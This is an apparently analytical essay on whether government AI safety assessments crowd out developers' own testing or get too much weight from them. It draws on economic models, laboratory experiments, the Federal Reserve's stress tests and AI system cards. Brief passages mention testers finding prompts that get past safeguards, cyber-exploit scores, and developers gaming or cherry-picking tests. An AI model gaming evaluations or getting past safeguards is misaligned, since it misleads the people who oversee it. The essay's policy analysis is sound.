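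A little overconfidence would also help. If every undecided developer followed its own test instead of tossing a coin, later developers would be right 84 per cent of the time rather than 75, because they could reliably infer earlier test results from earlier decisions. The overconfident developers would do no worse on average.

### Why would a developer stop testing?

In the example with the 71 per cent assessment, no test result can change any developer's decision, so a developer would have no reason to pay for a test to help it decide on that release. Economists call this crowding out, when people gather less private evidence because a public signal is available.

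Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, studied how much information people gather when their decisions affect one another. They found that people can use information efficiently without acquiring it efficiently. Developers whose matching motive was right for society (r = r*) would give every signal the right weight, but they might still do too much or too little testing.

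The economist Takashi Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, added a stage to Morris and Shin's model. Developers know how precise the public signal will be, and each then chooses the precision of its own test, b, and pays for it. When all of them choose the same precision, a little more is worth

(1 − r)²/[a + (1 − r)b]²

to each developer, which goes on improving its test until this equals the cost. If every unit of precision costs the same amount, c, the developers end up with

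b = 1/√c − a/(1 − r),

or with no private evidence once a is large enough to make this zero.

If r is zero, each unit of public precision replaces one unit of private precision, so developers' estimates are as accurate as before and they spend less on testing. If r is 0.75, each unit of public precision replaces four private units, because a government test also helps a developer predict what its rivals will do. A fairly imprecise government test can therefore replace a lot of private evidence.

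In the table, r is 0.75 and c is 1, so developers choose a precision of 1 if there is no government test.

| Precision of the government's test (a) | Precision each developer chooses (b) | Cost of its testing | Average squared error | Developers' total cost | Total cost if errors count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no test) | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 3.0 |
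| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

If a government test is one-eighth as precise as developers' own tests, developers halve the precision of theirs. The same government test raised the average squared error from 1 to 1.33 when private evidence was fixed, but raises it to 2.5 when developers can cut back their testing. A company whose decisions would typically be off by 10 points without the assessment would be off by about 16 with it. Developers stop testing once the government test's precision reaches 0.25, a quarter of the original precision of their own tests. Their decisions are then only as accurate as the government test, so accuracy improves only if that test is more precise than the ones it replaced.

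In Svensson's defence of public information, a public signal as precise as private information was always better than none. This is less reassuring if developers stop testing, because a government assessment only as precise as their own tests would then leave them no better informed than before.

### Do the savings make up for the lost accuracy?

Yet the developers' total cost, which is the cost of testing plus the cost of errors, falls in every row. Each squared error is weighted by 1 − r, or 0.25, as it is in developers' own payoffs. In economists' terms, gross welfare, which depends only on the accuracy of decisions, falls in the second and third rows, while net welfare, which also counts research costs, rises.

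Colombo and Femminis (2007) had already found, in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, that more public precision raises net welfare, however strong the matching motive, as long as its marginal cost is no higher than that of private precision. In the table, while developers are still testing, each unit of public precision is worth exactly c to them, because that is what a unit of their own precision costs.

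In this model, developers gain even though their decisions get worse, because they were testing more than was good for them as a group. With r at 0.75 and no government test, three-quarters of the reward for extra precision comes from getting closer to the average choice, which is a gain at the others' expense. Testing less saves the money developers were spending to get ahead of one another.

The result holds for every r only if each unit of precision costs the same. This might be roughly true when a company repeats a test many times with fresh questions. But once the company has done the easy tests, learning more may require new methods or scarce experts, and then the cost per unit rises. Ui showed that whenever this cost rises, more public precision can reduce net welfare if r is high enough.

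Crowding out is weaker when each additional unit of precision costs more than the last. In the example, if cost grows with the square of precision, a government precision of 0.125 reduces the developers' precision from 1 to 0.70, rather than to 0.5, and the average squared error rises to 1.88. But the savings are also smaller and may no longer make up for the harm from relying too much on the government's result. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) gives the values of r above which more public precision can do harm.

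| Cost of private precision | Decisions can get less accurate if r is above | Net welfare can fall if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| The same for each unit | 0 | never |
| Grows with the square of precision | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Grows with the fourth power | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Private evidence is fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is Morris and Shin's original threshold. The possibility of crowding out makes a public signal more dangerous than they thought if only accuracy matters, but less dangerous if research costs matter too. Ui also considered a government that does not know what testing costs and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. It should make its signal as precise as it can, because the worst case is when every unit of testing costs the same.

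This conclusion depends on how much errors matter. A developer that wrongly clears a dangerous model suffers some of the harm, but the victims of an attack suffer the rest. The table's final column therefore gives each squared error four times the weight it has in developers' payoffs. With that weighting, the total doubles as the government's precision rises from 0 to 0.25, and the government's test is better than no test only if its precision is above 0.5.

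When each unit of precision costs the same and developers are still testing, a more precise assessment makes society worse off if an error harms society more than 1/r times as much as it harms the developers as a group. With r at 0.75, that is only a third more, not four times as much. The most serious AI risks probably meet this condition, because a cyberattack or a weapon could do far more damage than a company is worth, and a company can't lose more than that. The saving on tests is then a poor argument for an imprecise assessment, though a precise one could still be worth having.

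### What if developers can choose exactly what to learn?

In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022), the cost of developers' research depends on how much it reduces their uncertainty. Halving the variance of an estimate always costs the same, whatever the starting variance, so each further unit of precision costs less than the one before. When there is a matching motive, this makes crowding out stronger than it would be with a constant cost per unit of precision. As the government publishes more, developers' total information, public and private, stays the same if r is zero, but if r is above zero it falls until they give up research altogether.

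Net welfare can now fall when r is as low as 0.38. When developers are doing a lot of research, a better public signal saves them a lot because they have more to cut. When they are close to giving up research, they have little left to save, but each further cut still makes their decisions worse.

Suppose r is 0.45, and developers give up research when the precision of what everyone knows reaches 1. As that precision rises from 0.96 to 1, the average squared error rises from 0.85 to 1, an increase of 17 per cent, but the developers' total cost, including research, rises by less than 2 per cent. For values of r between 0.38 and one half, the net harm is very small and occurs only in a narrow range of precision. The loss of accuracy is much larger, and it matters more if the public bears most of the harm from errors.

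When r is above one half, the same public signal can lead to either all developers testing or none testing. Research is worth more to a developer when its rivals are also doing it, because their decisions then follow the truth more closely and the developer needs to know the truth to match them. With r at 0.75, and in the same units, both outcomes are possible if public precision is between 1 and 1.33. If all developers are testing when it reaches 1.33, any further increase makes them stop, and their average squared error doubles.

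In this model, Ui finds that publishing nothing is still never the government's best choice, because developers who start out knowing almost nothing spend huge amounts on research.

The safety staff who run a company's tests are probably also the people who would read a government report, so reading it would leave them less time for testing. *Attention Misallocation, Social Welfare and Policy Implications* (Chen, Luo and Pei, 2015) models people who want to match one another's actions and have a limited capacity to study a public and a private signal. People with more capacity sometimes give less attention to the private signal, even when it is the more accurate one, because they want to know what everyone else knows. As a result, a public signal can do harm even when it is reasonably precise. But limited attention can also help, because people who barely have time to read the public signal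 rely on it less. In some cases, the group does better than if everyone had studied both signals perfectly.

### Who else uses a developer's tests?

When a developer cancels a test, it considers only its own savings and its own loss of information, though others might have used the results. What a company learns about how dangerous a capability level is also applies to its rivals' models, and a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) that gets past a safeguard has usually learned something about how to build a better one. A team with a launch deadline may give little weight to how its results could improve next year's safeguards.

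If developers stop testing because the government has an assessment, officials also lose a check on their own test, and flaws in the government's method become harder to find. Suppose two independent tests are each typically off by 10 points. Their results should differ by more than 28 points only about one time in 20, so a gap of 40 points would be a strong sign that one of the tests is faulty.

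Suppose, with invented figures, that extra testing would cost a developer $2 million and be worth $3 million to the developer and $4 million to everyone else. The government then issues an assessment that supplies some of the same knowledge, reducing the testing's value to $1 million for the developer and $2 million for everyone else. The developer cancels the testing because it would now cost more than it is worth to the developer. This saves $2 million, but society, including the developer, loses $3 million in benefits, so the cancellation does $1 million of net harm. The assessment supplies the other $4 million of the testing's original value, but society would have had that anyway. The assessment therefore does harm overall unless it also supplies knowledge that the testing would have missed, worth more than $1 million plus whatever the assessment cost the government.

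If five companies each pay for the same study of how quickly hospitals repair their software, four of the studies may add little, and a government can save money by doing the study once and sharing the result. It would be much worse to lose five different attempts to break five companies' safeguards. So a shared assessment of attackers and defences seems less likely to displace valuable research than a shared verdict on whether models are safe to release.

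Developers' failure to count benefits to others isn't inevitable, either. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) studies firms whose investments, for instance in AI, affect other firms. It finds that a well-designed subsidy can lead firms both to gather information and to use it in society's interest, even though nobody can verify what they have gathered. The subsidy rewards investment rather than safety testing, so it isn't a ready-made policy for AI developers. But the result suggests that a company facing the right costs and benefits when it decides will also have better reasons to gather information beforehand. For example, a developer that had to pay for the damage from a wrong clearance would have more to gain from its own tests.

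### Can an assessment make developers test more?

In the models of crowding out, good and bad news have the same effect, because either makes developers less uncertain. But for a yes-or-no decision, it matters whether the news is good or bad, because a test is worth running only if its result could change the decision, and an assessment can make such a change more or less likely.

Suppose a company will hold its model back if it puts the chance that the model is dangerous above 20 per cent. Its own test and the government's are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows how its estimate of the danger changes if it starts out confident and if it starts out less sure.

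| Company's first estimate | Government's finding | Estimate after it | If its own test then warns of danger | If its own test then finds none | Could its test change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% | 11% | 2% | No |
| 5% | Favourable | 2% | 5% | 1% | No |
| 5% | Adverse | 11% | 22% | 5% | Yes |
| 15% | None | 15% | 29% | 7% | Yes |
| 15% | Favourable | 7% | 15% | 3% | No |
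| 15% | Adverse | 29% | 49% | 15% | Yes |

In this example, a confident company has no reason to test its model until the government finds a problem. The less confident company would have tested anyway, but a favourable finding removes its reason to do so. Only a favourable finding can therefore discourage testing, yet a company's own test is most useful to the public when the government has wrongly cleared a dangerous model.

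Expecting a government assessment can encourage a company to run its own test, even before anyone knows what the assessment will find. A company that initially puts the risk at 5 per cent wouldn't hold back because of one warning, so its own test is of no use alone. If it knows a free government assessment is coming, the test becomes useful, because two warnings together would raise its estimate to 22 per cent, enough to make it hold back.

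*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) supports this idea with a theory and a laboratory experiment. It reports that when one answer was more likely than the other at the start, the promise of free information led people to acquire more costly information. If both answers are equally likely and mistakes in either direction are equally bad, a test that is right 70 per cent of the time adds nothing to a free assessment of the same quality, because a company with conflicting results can do no better than follow the free one. AI companies that think their models are very probably safe are closer to the case in which free information encourages research, though the laboratory subjects, unlike these companies, had no product to sell.

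A company with a product to sell also has a reason to run more tests after an adverse finding, because it wants to rebut the finding. The extra tests may reveal something new, but the company can also keep testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time. If a company runs three independent versions of the test, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one will clear the model. Anyone who sees only that result will think the company has good evidence against the government's finding. If the company publishes all three results, two or more will usually indicate that the model is dangerous.

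## Do people give shared signals too much weight in practice?

In the earlier examples, developers give the government's score a weight of 0.8 because, in the model, everyone reasons perfectly about everyone else. Real people might not reason this well, but that's hard to check outside a laboratory. The right weight depends on how precise each signal is and how much people gain from matching one another, and an experimenter can set both.

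### How much weight do people give a public signal when matching pays?

In *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information* (2010), the economists Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann turned Morris and Shin's model into a two-player guessing game and ran it with 288 people in Strasbourg, mainly students. In each round, a computer drew a number between 50 and 450. Both players in a pair saw the same hint, which was within 10 of the number, and each also saw a private hint of the same accuracy. Players lost points for guessing far from the number, far from their partner's guess, or both, depending on the stage of the experiment. The balance between the two penalties set the matching motive, r. Partners changed at random each round, and players earned about €24 on average.

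*Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) reports the average weights from a larger set of sessions, which included a matching motive of 0.75. The table shows these averages as weights on the public hint.

| Matching motive (r) | Accurate weight | Weight people gave | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
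| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

When only accuracy counted, people weighted the two hints almost equally, as they should. They gave the public hint more weight as matching became more valuable, but the increase was only about a third to a half of what the model predicts. In the 2010 sessions, a matching motive of 0.25 had no statistically clear effect. With a matching motive of 0.25 or 0.5, people did not move towards the equilibrium weight over 20 or 30 rounds.

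A weight of 0.66 is close to the 0.69 from Svensson's first shortcut, in which a company works out what its rivals would do if they cared only about accuracy, and stops there. Economists call this level-2 reasoning. (Level 1 is to choose one's own best estimate and ignore what others will do.)

People also misjudged what their partners believed. When the two hints are equally good, a player predicting the partner's estimate should put a weight of 0.25 on their own private hint and 0.75 on the public one. Cornand and Heinemann found an average weight of 0.43 on the private hint in sessions where they asked about this early, and 0.28 in other sessions, where players had already played 45 rounds. Experience seems to have taught people how much a public hint influences other people's estimates. But this mistake explains only part of the gap between people's choices and the equilibrium.

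### Did the public signal leave people worse off?

Cornand and Heinemann's experiment didn't test the effect on welfare directly. They left out the part of Morris and Shin's payoff in which one person's gain from matching others is another person's loss, because they thought including it would make the task too demanding. They estimated the effect on welfare by putting the observed behaviour into the original model.

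If a public and a private signal are equally precise and everyone gives the public one a weight of 0.66, society's loss is 0.55 in the units of the earlier tables. The loss would be 0.50 at the accurate weight, 0.68 in equilibrium and 1.00 with no public signal. So people relied too much on the public signal but would still have been much worse off without it.

Cornand and Heinemann also show that if everyone stops at level 2, a more precise public signal always reduces the loss. With r at 0.75, the government test that was typically off by 28 points raised perfectly rational developers' loss from 1.00 to 1.33. Level-2 developers would give it a weight of only 0.19, rather than 0.33, and their loss would fall to 0.94. Each of them gives the public signal extra weight but doesn't allow for the others doing the same. The assessment can be worse than none only if developers do allow for that.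 If they did and reasoned no further, their own tests would still have to be more than 1.6 times as precise as the government's for the assessment to do harm.

The averages hide large differences between people. With r at 0.75, about 27 per cent of players gave the public hint at least as much weight as the equilibrium predicts, and nearly half of those ignored their private hint. About another 14 per cent gave their private hint more weight than the public one. When Cornand and Heinemann put the whole mixture into the model, a more precise public signal still helped, mainly because the mixture included players whose weights were more extreme than any amount of reasoning about others would explain. Without those players, a more precise public signal could do harm when r was above 0.75 and the private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one. If a company's own test is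 typically off by 10 points, the government's test would have to be typically off by more than 45 to meet the second condition.

This is reassuring about good public signals but less so about bad ones, since all the hints in the game were equally precise. Baeriswyl and Cornand ran a similar experiment with unequal hints. As Cornand and Heinemann describe the results, people gave the more precise hint more weight, but still gave the less precise one too much. When the public hint was the less precise one, this error added to the weight it gained from people's incentive to match each other. In one such treatment, behaviour was indistinguishable from the equilibrium.

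The harm Morris and Shin describe requires an imprecise public signal, and people's limited reasoning may not protect them in that case. A government assessment of misalignment is therefore more worrying than the averages in the table suggest, because the government may know much less about misalignment than developers do. If the government's test is better than the developers' own, the same error leads people to give it too little weight, and a motive to match others can help by moving them closer to the right weight.

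Limited reasoning can also cause its own harm when agreement benefits society. In a case where society gains everything that developers gain from matching, r is 0.75 and the public signal has a precision of 1, society's loss rises from 0.27 to 0.29 if level-2 developers double the precision of their own tests from 0.5 to 1. The developers trust their own results more, so they move further apart, and the gain in accuracy doesn't make up for it.

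In these games, the hints appeared on the screen at no cost. A developer, by contrast, has to decide how closely to read a government report. Wanting to match other developers could lead it to study the report more carefully than its own results, and then also to give the report more weight.

### Why did voters follow an expert when agreement earned them nothing?

People can rely too much on a public signal even when they aren't rewarded for matching each other. In *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017) had committees at the University of Edinburgh vote on which of two boxes held a prize. Each member had a private hint that was right 65 per cent of the time. In some committees, everyone also saw a public hint (the "expert information") that was right 70 per cent of the time. The majority vote decided the committee's answer, and members earned money only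 if that answer was correct.

The expert is right 70 per cent of the time and a private hint 65 per cent, so someone choosing alone should follow the expert when the two conflict. But if all 15 members of a committee vote according to their private hints, the majority is right about 89 per cent of the time. If all members followed the same rule, they would do best by voting for their own hint in 97 per cent of conflicts. Members of 15-person committees did so in only 31 per cent.

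| | 7 members, no expert | 7 members, expert | 15 members, no expert | 15 members, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 70.0% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 70.0% |
| Majority agreed with the expert | – | 97.8% | – | 100% |

In the committees of 15, all 360 decisions followed the expert, so the committees did exactly as well as the expert alone, even though each member also had a hint of their own. Among the committees of seven, the difference between those with an expert and those without one wasn't statistically significant. The committees of seven without an expert did worse than they would have if members had always followed their only hint, which members voted against about 15 per cent of the time.

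The expert was influential because it was more accurate than any one member, not simply because everyone could see it. When Kawamura and Vlaseros lowered the public hint's accuracy to 60 per cent, members followed their own hints in 82 per cent of conflicts. Presentation also mattered. In another version, members learned only at the start that the prize would be in the blue box 70 per cent of the time. They followed their own hints in 60 per cent of conflicts, though the majority still chose the blue box in 92 per cent of decisions.

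Answers to a questionnaire may help explain why. Members could choose whether a computer would cast all 15 votes according to the private hints or the expert. In the main version, 60 per cent chose the expert, although following the hints would have been about 19 percentage points more accurate. Across the versions of the experiment, fewer than a third of those who understood the value of combining hints thought that most of their committee would agree. The rest may have decided that voting for their own hint was pointless.

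An official or customer who treats five companies' agreement as five independent opinions is in much the same position as these committees, even though developers don't vote on releases. A developer deciding alone may be right to follow a better government test, but if all five do so, the industry can lose a lot of evidence.

Talking may help. In an experiment in *Why Do Committees Work?*, members sent one another messages about their private hints before voting. They mostly told the truth and expected others to do the same, and their decisions were better than standard theory predicts. However, the experiment had no expert to compete with the messages.

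### Why do other experiments find that people trust themselves too much?

A large body of research suggests that people give shared signals too little weight. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), the economist Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 experiments on social learning, in which people see others' earlier choices, as in the cascades described above. When people would have earned more by following others against their own hint, they failed to do so more than half the time. On average, they went against their own hint only if the odds that it was wrong were better than two to one, though anything better than even odds should have been enough.

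Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people discount an adviser's opinion relative to their own. A plausible explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one, which might matter to a government testing centre that makes one conspicuous mistake.

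Rewards for matching explain part of the difference between these results and the guessing game. Without such a reward, the Strasbourg players gave the public hint no extra weight, and most social learning and advice experiments don't offer one. But the Edinburgh voters followed the expert without one. When the expert's hint conflicted with a voter's own, the odds that the voter's was wrong were only about 1.3 to one, well below Weizsäcker's two to one.

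Kawamura and Vlaseros told voters exactly how accurate the expert was, giving them the percentages and a 20-sided die to make the percentages easier to grasp. In a social learning experiment, people have to infer what earlier players knew from their choices, and they can reasonably doubt that those choices were sensible. So people may defer readily to a source whose accuracy they know but resist one whose accuracy they must work out. This is a guess, because no experiment here varied only whether people knew the source's accuracy.

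This affects the cascades in the previous section, where a government assessment that was right 71 per cent of the time led every developer to ignore their own test, which was right 70 per cent of the time. Developers who needed odds of two to one before going against their own tests would keep following them until the assessment was right more than 82 per cent of the time. An assessment that made them ignore their tests would then be more accurate than the 75 per cent they could reach by watching one another.

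When a harm requires several companies to fail together, giving the government's assessment too little weight is also much safer than giving it too much. Suppose the government's test and a company's own test are equally precise, each typically off by 10 points. If the company gives the government's result a weight of either 0.3 or 0.7, its typical error is 7.6 points, compared with 7.1 at the correct weight of 0.5. But with a weight of 0.3, only 16 per cent of the error variance is common to all developers, compared with 84 per cent at 0.7.

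The two tendencies could partly cancel. A developer that would give the government's score a weight of only 0.3 if matching didn't matter is treating its own test as 2.3 times as precise as it really is. If every developer did this and r were 0.75, the equilibrium weight on the government's score would be 0.63 rather than 0.8. That is still more than its precision justifies, but the harm would be small.

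### Why did the Federal Reserve keep its bank model secret?

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has worried publicly about banks copying its assessment of their risks. Each year it runs a stress test, using its own models to estimate how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must hold. Banks also have their own models, so each has both a private estimate of its risks and an official one.

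The Fed explained its secrecy in a 2017 notice, *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models Used in the Federal Reserve's Supervisory Stress Test*. If banks knew every detail, they could change their businesses to get a better result without reducing their risks, and they might all end up holding the same assets. They might also adopt models like the Fed's instead of learning to measure risk themselves. The Fed called this a "model monoculture" and warned that it could miss risks specific to one bank. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, had raised the same concern in a 2013 speech, *Stress Testing Banks: What Have We Learned?* He said that differences between the Fed's results and the banks' own were informative, and that identical models could fail together.

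The Fed feared an extreme form of crowding out, in which banks would stop producing independent evidence altogether. The notice and the speech show what an experienced regulator expected, but neither includes a measurement of how many banks would copy the model.

As a compromise, the Fed agreed in 2019 to publish more about its models' equations and variables. It also agreed to publish the loss rates the models produced for groups of similar loans and the results for some hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks could then learn roughly how the models behaved without being able to rebuild them.

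Banks wanted more disclosure, and in December 2024 several of their trade groups sued the Fed over the test's secrecy. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish full documentation of the models and to invite public comment before making any major change to them. It argued that openness would make the test more accountable and that outsiders' comments would improve the models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who had led its bank supervision, voted against the proposal and warned that it would weaken the test and make it easier to game.

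Better models can make up for the risk of a shared error, but the improvement has to be large. If a bank's model and the Fed's are equally precise and their errors are independent, averaging their results gives twice the precision of either model alone. So if the bank drops its own model and uses the Fed's, public comment would have to double the precision of the Fed's model to restore the lost accuracy. If only a few banks copied the Fed's model, though, a much smaller improvement would justify publishing it.

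In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analyze whether a regulator should reveal its stress-test model to banks. In their theory, revealing the model leads banks to game it. But if the model is secret, a bank that can't tell whether an asset will make it fail the test may avoid the asset even when the investment would benefit society. The regulator can counter this by making the secret test easier to pass, but revealing some information about the model may still be better, for instance if capital shortfalls would do little harm.

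The American threshold for a "covered" AI model involves the same choice. A developer that knows the benchmark in detail could train a model to score just below the threshold, while one that knows nothing about it might hold back a useful defensive tool. But Leitner and Williams analyze gaming and don't address whether banks or developers would share a regulator's errors.

### Do professionals follow public information?

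The best evidence that matching others' actions matters to professionals comes from lending. In *Public Information and Coordination* (2011), Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a change to Argentina's credit registry that forced lenders to share their negative assessments of borrowers. Lenders learned nothing new when their own assessments became public, but they still cut lending to those borrowers because they expected the borrowers' other lenders to react.

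Few studies outside a laboratory separate the two uses of a public signal this cleanly. The lender's evidence about the borrower stayed the same, and only its expectations about other lenders changed. It had good reason to care what they would do, since a firm that loses its other loans is more likely to default. An earlier version of the study, cited by Cornand and Heinemann, found that publicity raised defaults on average and left firms borrowing from fewer lenders. It is harder to say whether that was bad for society, because some of those firms may have deserved less credit.

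Official forecasts also influence economic forecasters. Ippei Fujiwara's *Is the Central Bank's Publication of Economic Forecasts Influential?* (2005) found that the Bank of Japan's forecasts influenced those of private forecasters, while theirs didn't influence the bank's. But it is sensible to move towards an accurate forecast, and the Romers found that the Federal Reserve forecast better than private firms, so some clustering is desirable. To show overreliance, a study would have to find that forecasters would have made smaller errors if they had moved less.

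Research on the Fed's public statements comes a little closer to that. Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) studied how markets reacted to remarks by members of the committee that sets interest rates. They argued that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. This fits Morris and Shin's theory, but it concerns markets with many traders, while AI has only a handful of leading developers.

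### How much do students, voters and banks resemble AI developers?

There are few AI developers, which should limit the harm from relying too much on a shared assessment. In the Edinburgh experiment, an expert clearly harmed committees of 15 but not committees of seven. If five people each vote according to their own hint, and each hint is right 65 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 76 per cent of the time. Blindly following an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time would therefore lower their accuracy by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for a committee of 15.

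Developers probably think harder about one another than students who change partners every round, because they employ people to study their competitors and will face the same rivals and testing centre many times. That could bring them closer to the equilibrium weight and remove the protection that limited reasoning gave the students. But developers also know far more about their own tests than a student knows about a number on a screen, so they are more likely to discount the government's results, as people discount advice.

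Every participant in Strasbourg and Edinburgh was told exactly how accurate each signal was, but no developer has that information. If how much people defer to a signal depends on knowing its accuracy, developers may give too little weight to a test from a government that says little about its methods, and too much to one published with a misleadingly small error margin.

Banks are in several respects the closest match to AI developers. They are large organisations with specialist staff and their own models, and a powerful government assesses them all. But a bad stress test can force a bank to hold more capital, so it has a reason to care about the Fed's model even if it thinks the model is wrong. AI developers have less reason to care because the American process for AI models is voluntary, although they may still want to please officials who could later make it compulsory.

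Differences among individuals may matter more than the average when a single release is enough to do the damage. If five developers were like five players drawn at random from the Strasbourg game with r at 0.75, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one of them gave the public signal at least its full equilibrium weight. If the government wrongly cleared a dangerous model, that developer would be the most likely to release it, however sensibly the other four weighed their evidence.

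## Do AI developers lean on government assessments today?

There is little public evidence that AI developers give government assessments too much weight. Their publications suggest that they rely mainly on their own tests when deciding what to release. But they publish very little about how they weigh different kinds of evidence, so outsiders could easily miss any overreliance.

A developer that relied too much on the government might change its own estimate of a risk more than the government's accuracy justified. It might also test less for the dangers the government tests for, or make the same mistakes as other developers that used the same assessor.

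### How far do developers revise their own judgement?

If we knew a developer's judgement before and after it saw an assessment, we could calculate how much weight it gave the assessment. In the earlier example, the company's own test gave a score of 62 and the government's gave 40, a difference of 22 points. If the company then set its level of caution at 44.4, it would have moved 17.6 of those 22 points, a weight of 0.8.

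Developers don't usually publish their judgements in this form. The weight would also be hard to interpret without knowing the precision of the government's test, which may be low. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. If this raised the government's typical error from 10 points to 20, and the company's stayed at 10, the correct weight would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The company's best estimate would then be 57.6, so a developer that hardly reacts to a government finding may be using it properly.

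The best available evidence comes from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and the tests they have run on it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68 per cent were internal. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of developers' internal teams, which outside assessors can complement. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats outside tests as "additional evidence" for claims about a model.

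Counting tests doesn't show how much each one matters, since a single government test could outweigh ten internal ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, the company tests several versions of a model during training and makes the final determination itself. Its evidence includes automated tests, trials of how much the model helps people, and third-party assessments, but the card doesn't specify how much weight each gets.

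In one case, involving cyber capabilities, Anthropic kept to its own ranking of its models. According to the security company NeuralTrust, UK AISI found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Anthropic's more restricted model, Mythos 5, in attacks on simulated networks. In two of Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 scored higher than the older Opus 4.8 but lower than Mythos 5. It solved 33.7 per cent of the challenges in a test of multi-stage operations, compared with 24.4 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 47.0 per cent for Mythos 5. In a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, it produced full working exploits in 52.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 88.4 per cent for Mythos 5.

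Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 but worse than Mythos 5. If it had deferred to UK AISI, it would have rated Opus 5 and Mythos 5 about equal. Its conclusion may well be right, because writing exploits and working through a network are different skills. Either way, Anthropic doesn't appear to have given too much weight to the government result.

Anthropic seems to rely more on its own earlier assessments. It had judged that Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, posed a very low risk of misalignment. It gave Opus 5 the same rating, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it could be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason, so one company can repeat an error across its models without any government involvement.

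Companies' safety policies don't show whether developers lean on government assessments. Stelling and colleagues found that the policies they assessed don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Without knowing who decides, an outsider can hardly tell whose evidence that person finds most convincing.

Government findings affect safeguards. The UK government says UK AISI works with companies to strengthen models' protections. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic at one point gave the institute's researchers internal security information and models at several stages of development, and changed its defences because of their findings.

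But a developer can act on a finding of this kind without trusting the government. If a tester finds a prompt that gets past a safeguard, the developer can try the prompt itself. It can't check a favourable finding in the same way, because failing to break a safeguard doesn't show that nobody else could. Overreliance is therefore a greater danger with favourable findings than with unfavourable ones.

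### Do developers test less where governments test?

Governments test cyber risk heavily, yet developers still appear to do their own work on it, which is some evidence that government testing isn't crowding out private tests. Anthropic reported five tests of Opus 5's cyber capabilities besides UK AISI's, two of them new to its system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, lists four cyber tests, followed by those of the American centre, UK AISI and the security company Irregular.

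This is weak evidence against crowding out, because developers and governments both have good reason to concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities. A developer that runs five cyber tests might have run eight if the government had run none. Finding out would require comparing a developer's testing before and after a change in government testing that was unrelated to how dangerous the capabilities are.

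Anthropic sometimes skips expensive studies. It may leave out trials with human participants for a model that doesn't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. Crowding out follows the same reasoning, although here the reassurance comes from Anthropic's own knowledge of earlier models. A favourable government assessment could have the same effect.

In June 2026 Anthropic promised to lend technical staff and computing power to government testing, and to contribute evaluations that the government could use across the industry. This should make government tests more precise, but it could also make them less independent of developers' own tests and carry Anthropic's errors into the government's assessments of every company's models.

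### What does public silence about bad findings mean?

The Belfer Center study examined whether AI companies act on the risks that outsiders find. Its sample of 449 reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026, contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they were empirical results about an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies.

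Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86.0 per cent), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

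Companies documented a response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14 per cent. This may suggest that developers give outside findings too little weight, but a company could fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps to avoid alerting attackers to the weakness. It could also announce the fix without crediting whoever found the fault, or already have found the fault itself. The share of findings that led to some action could therefore be anywhere from 14 per cent to nearly all of them.

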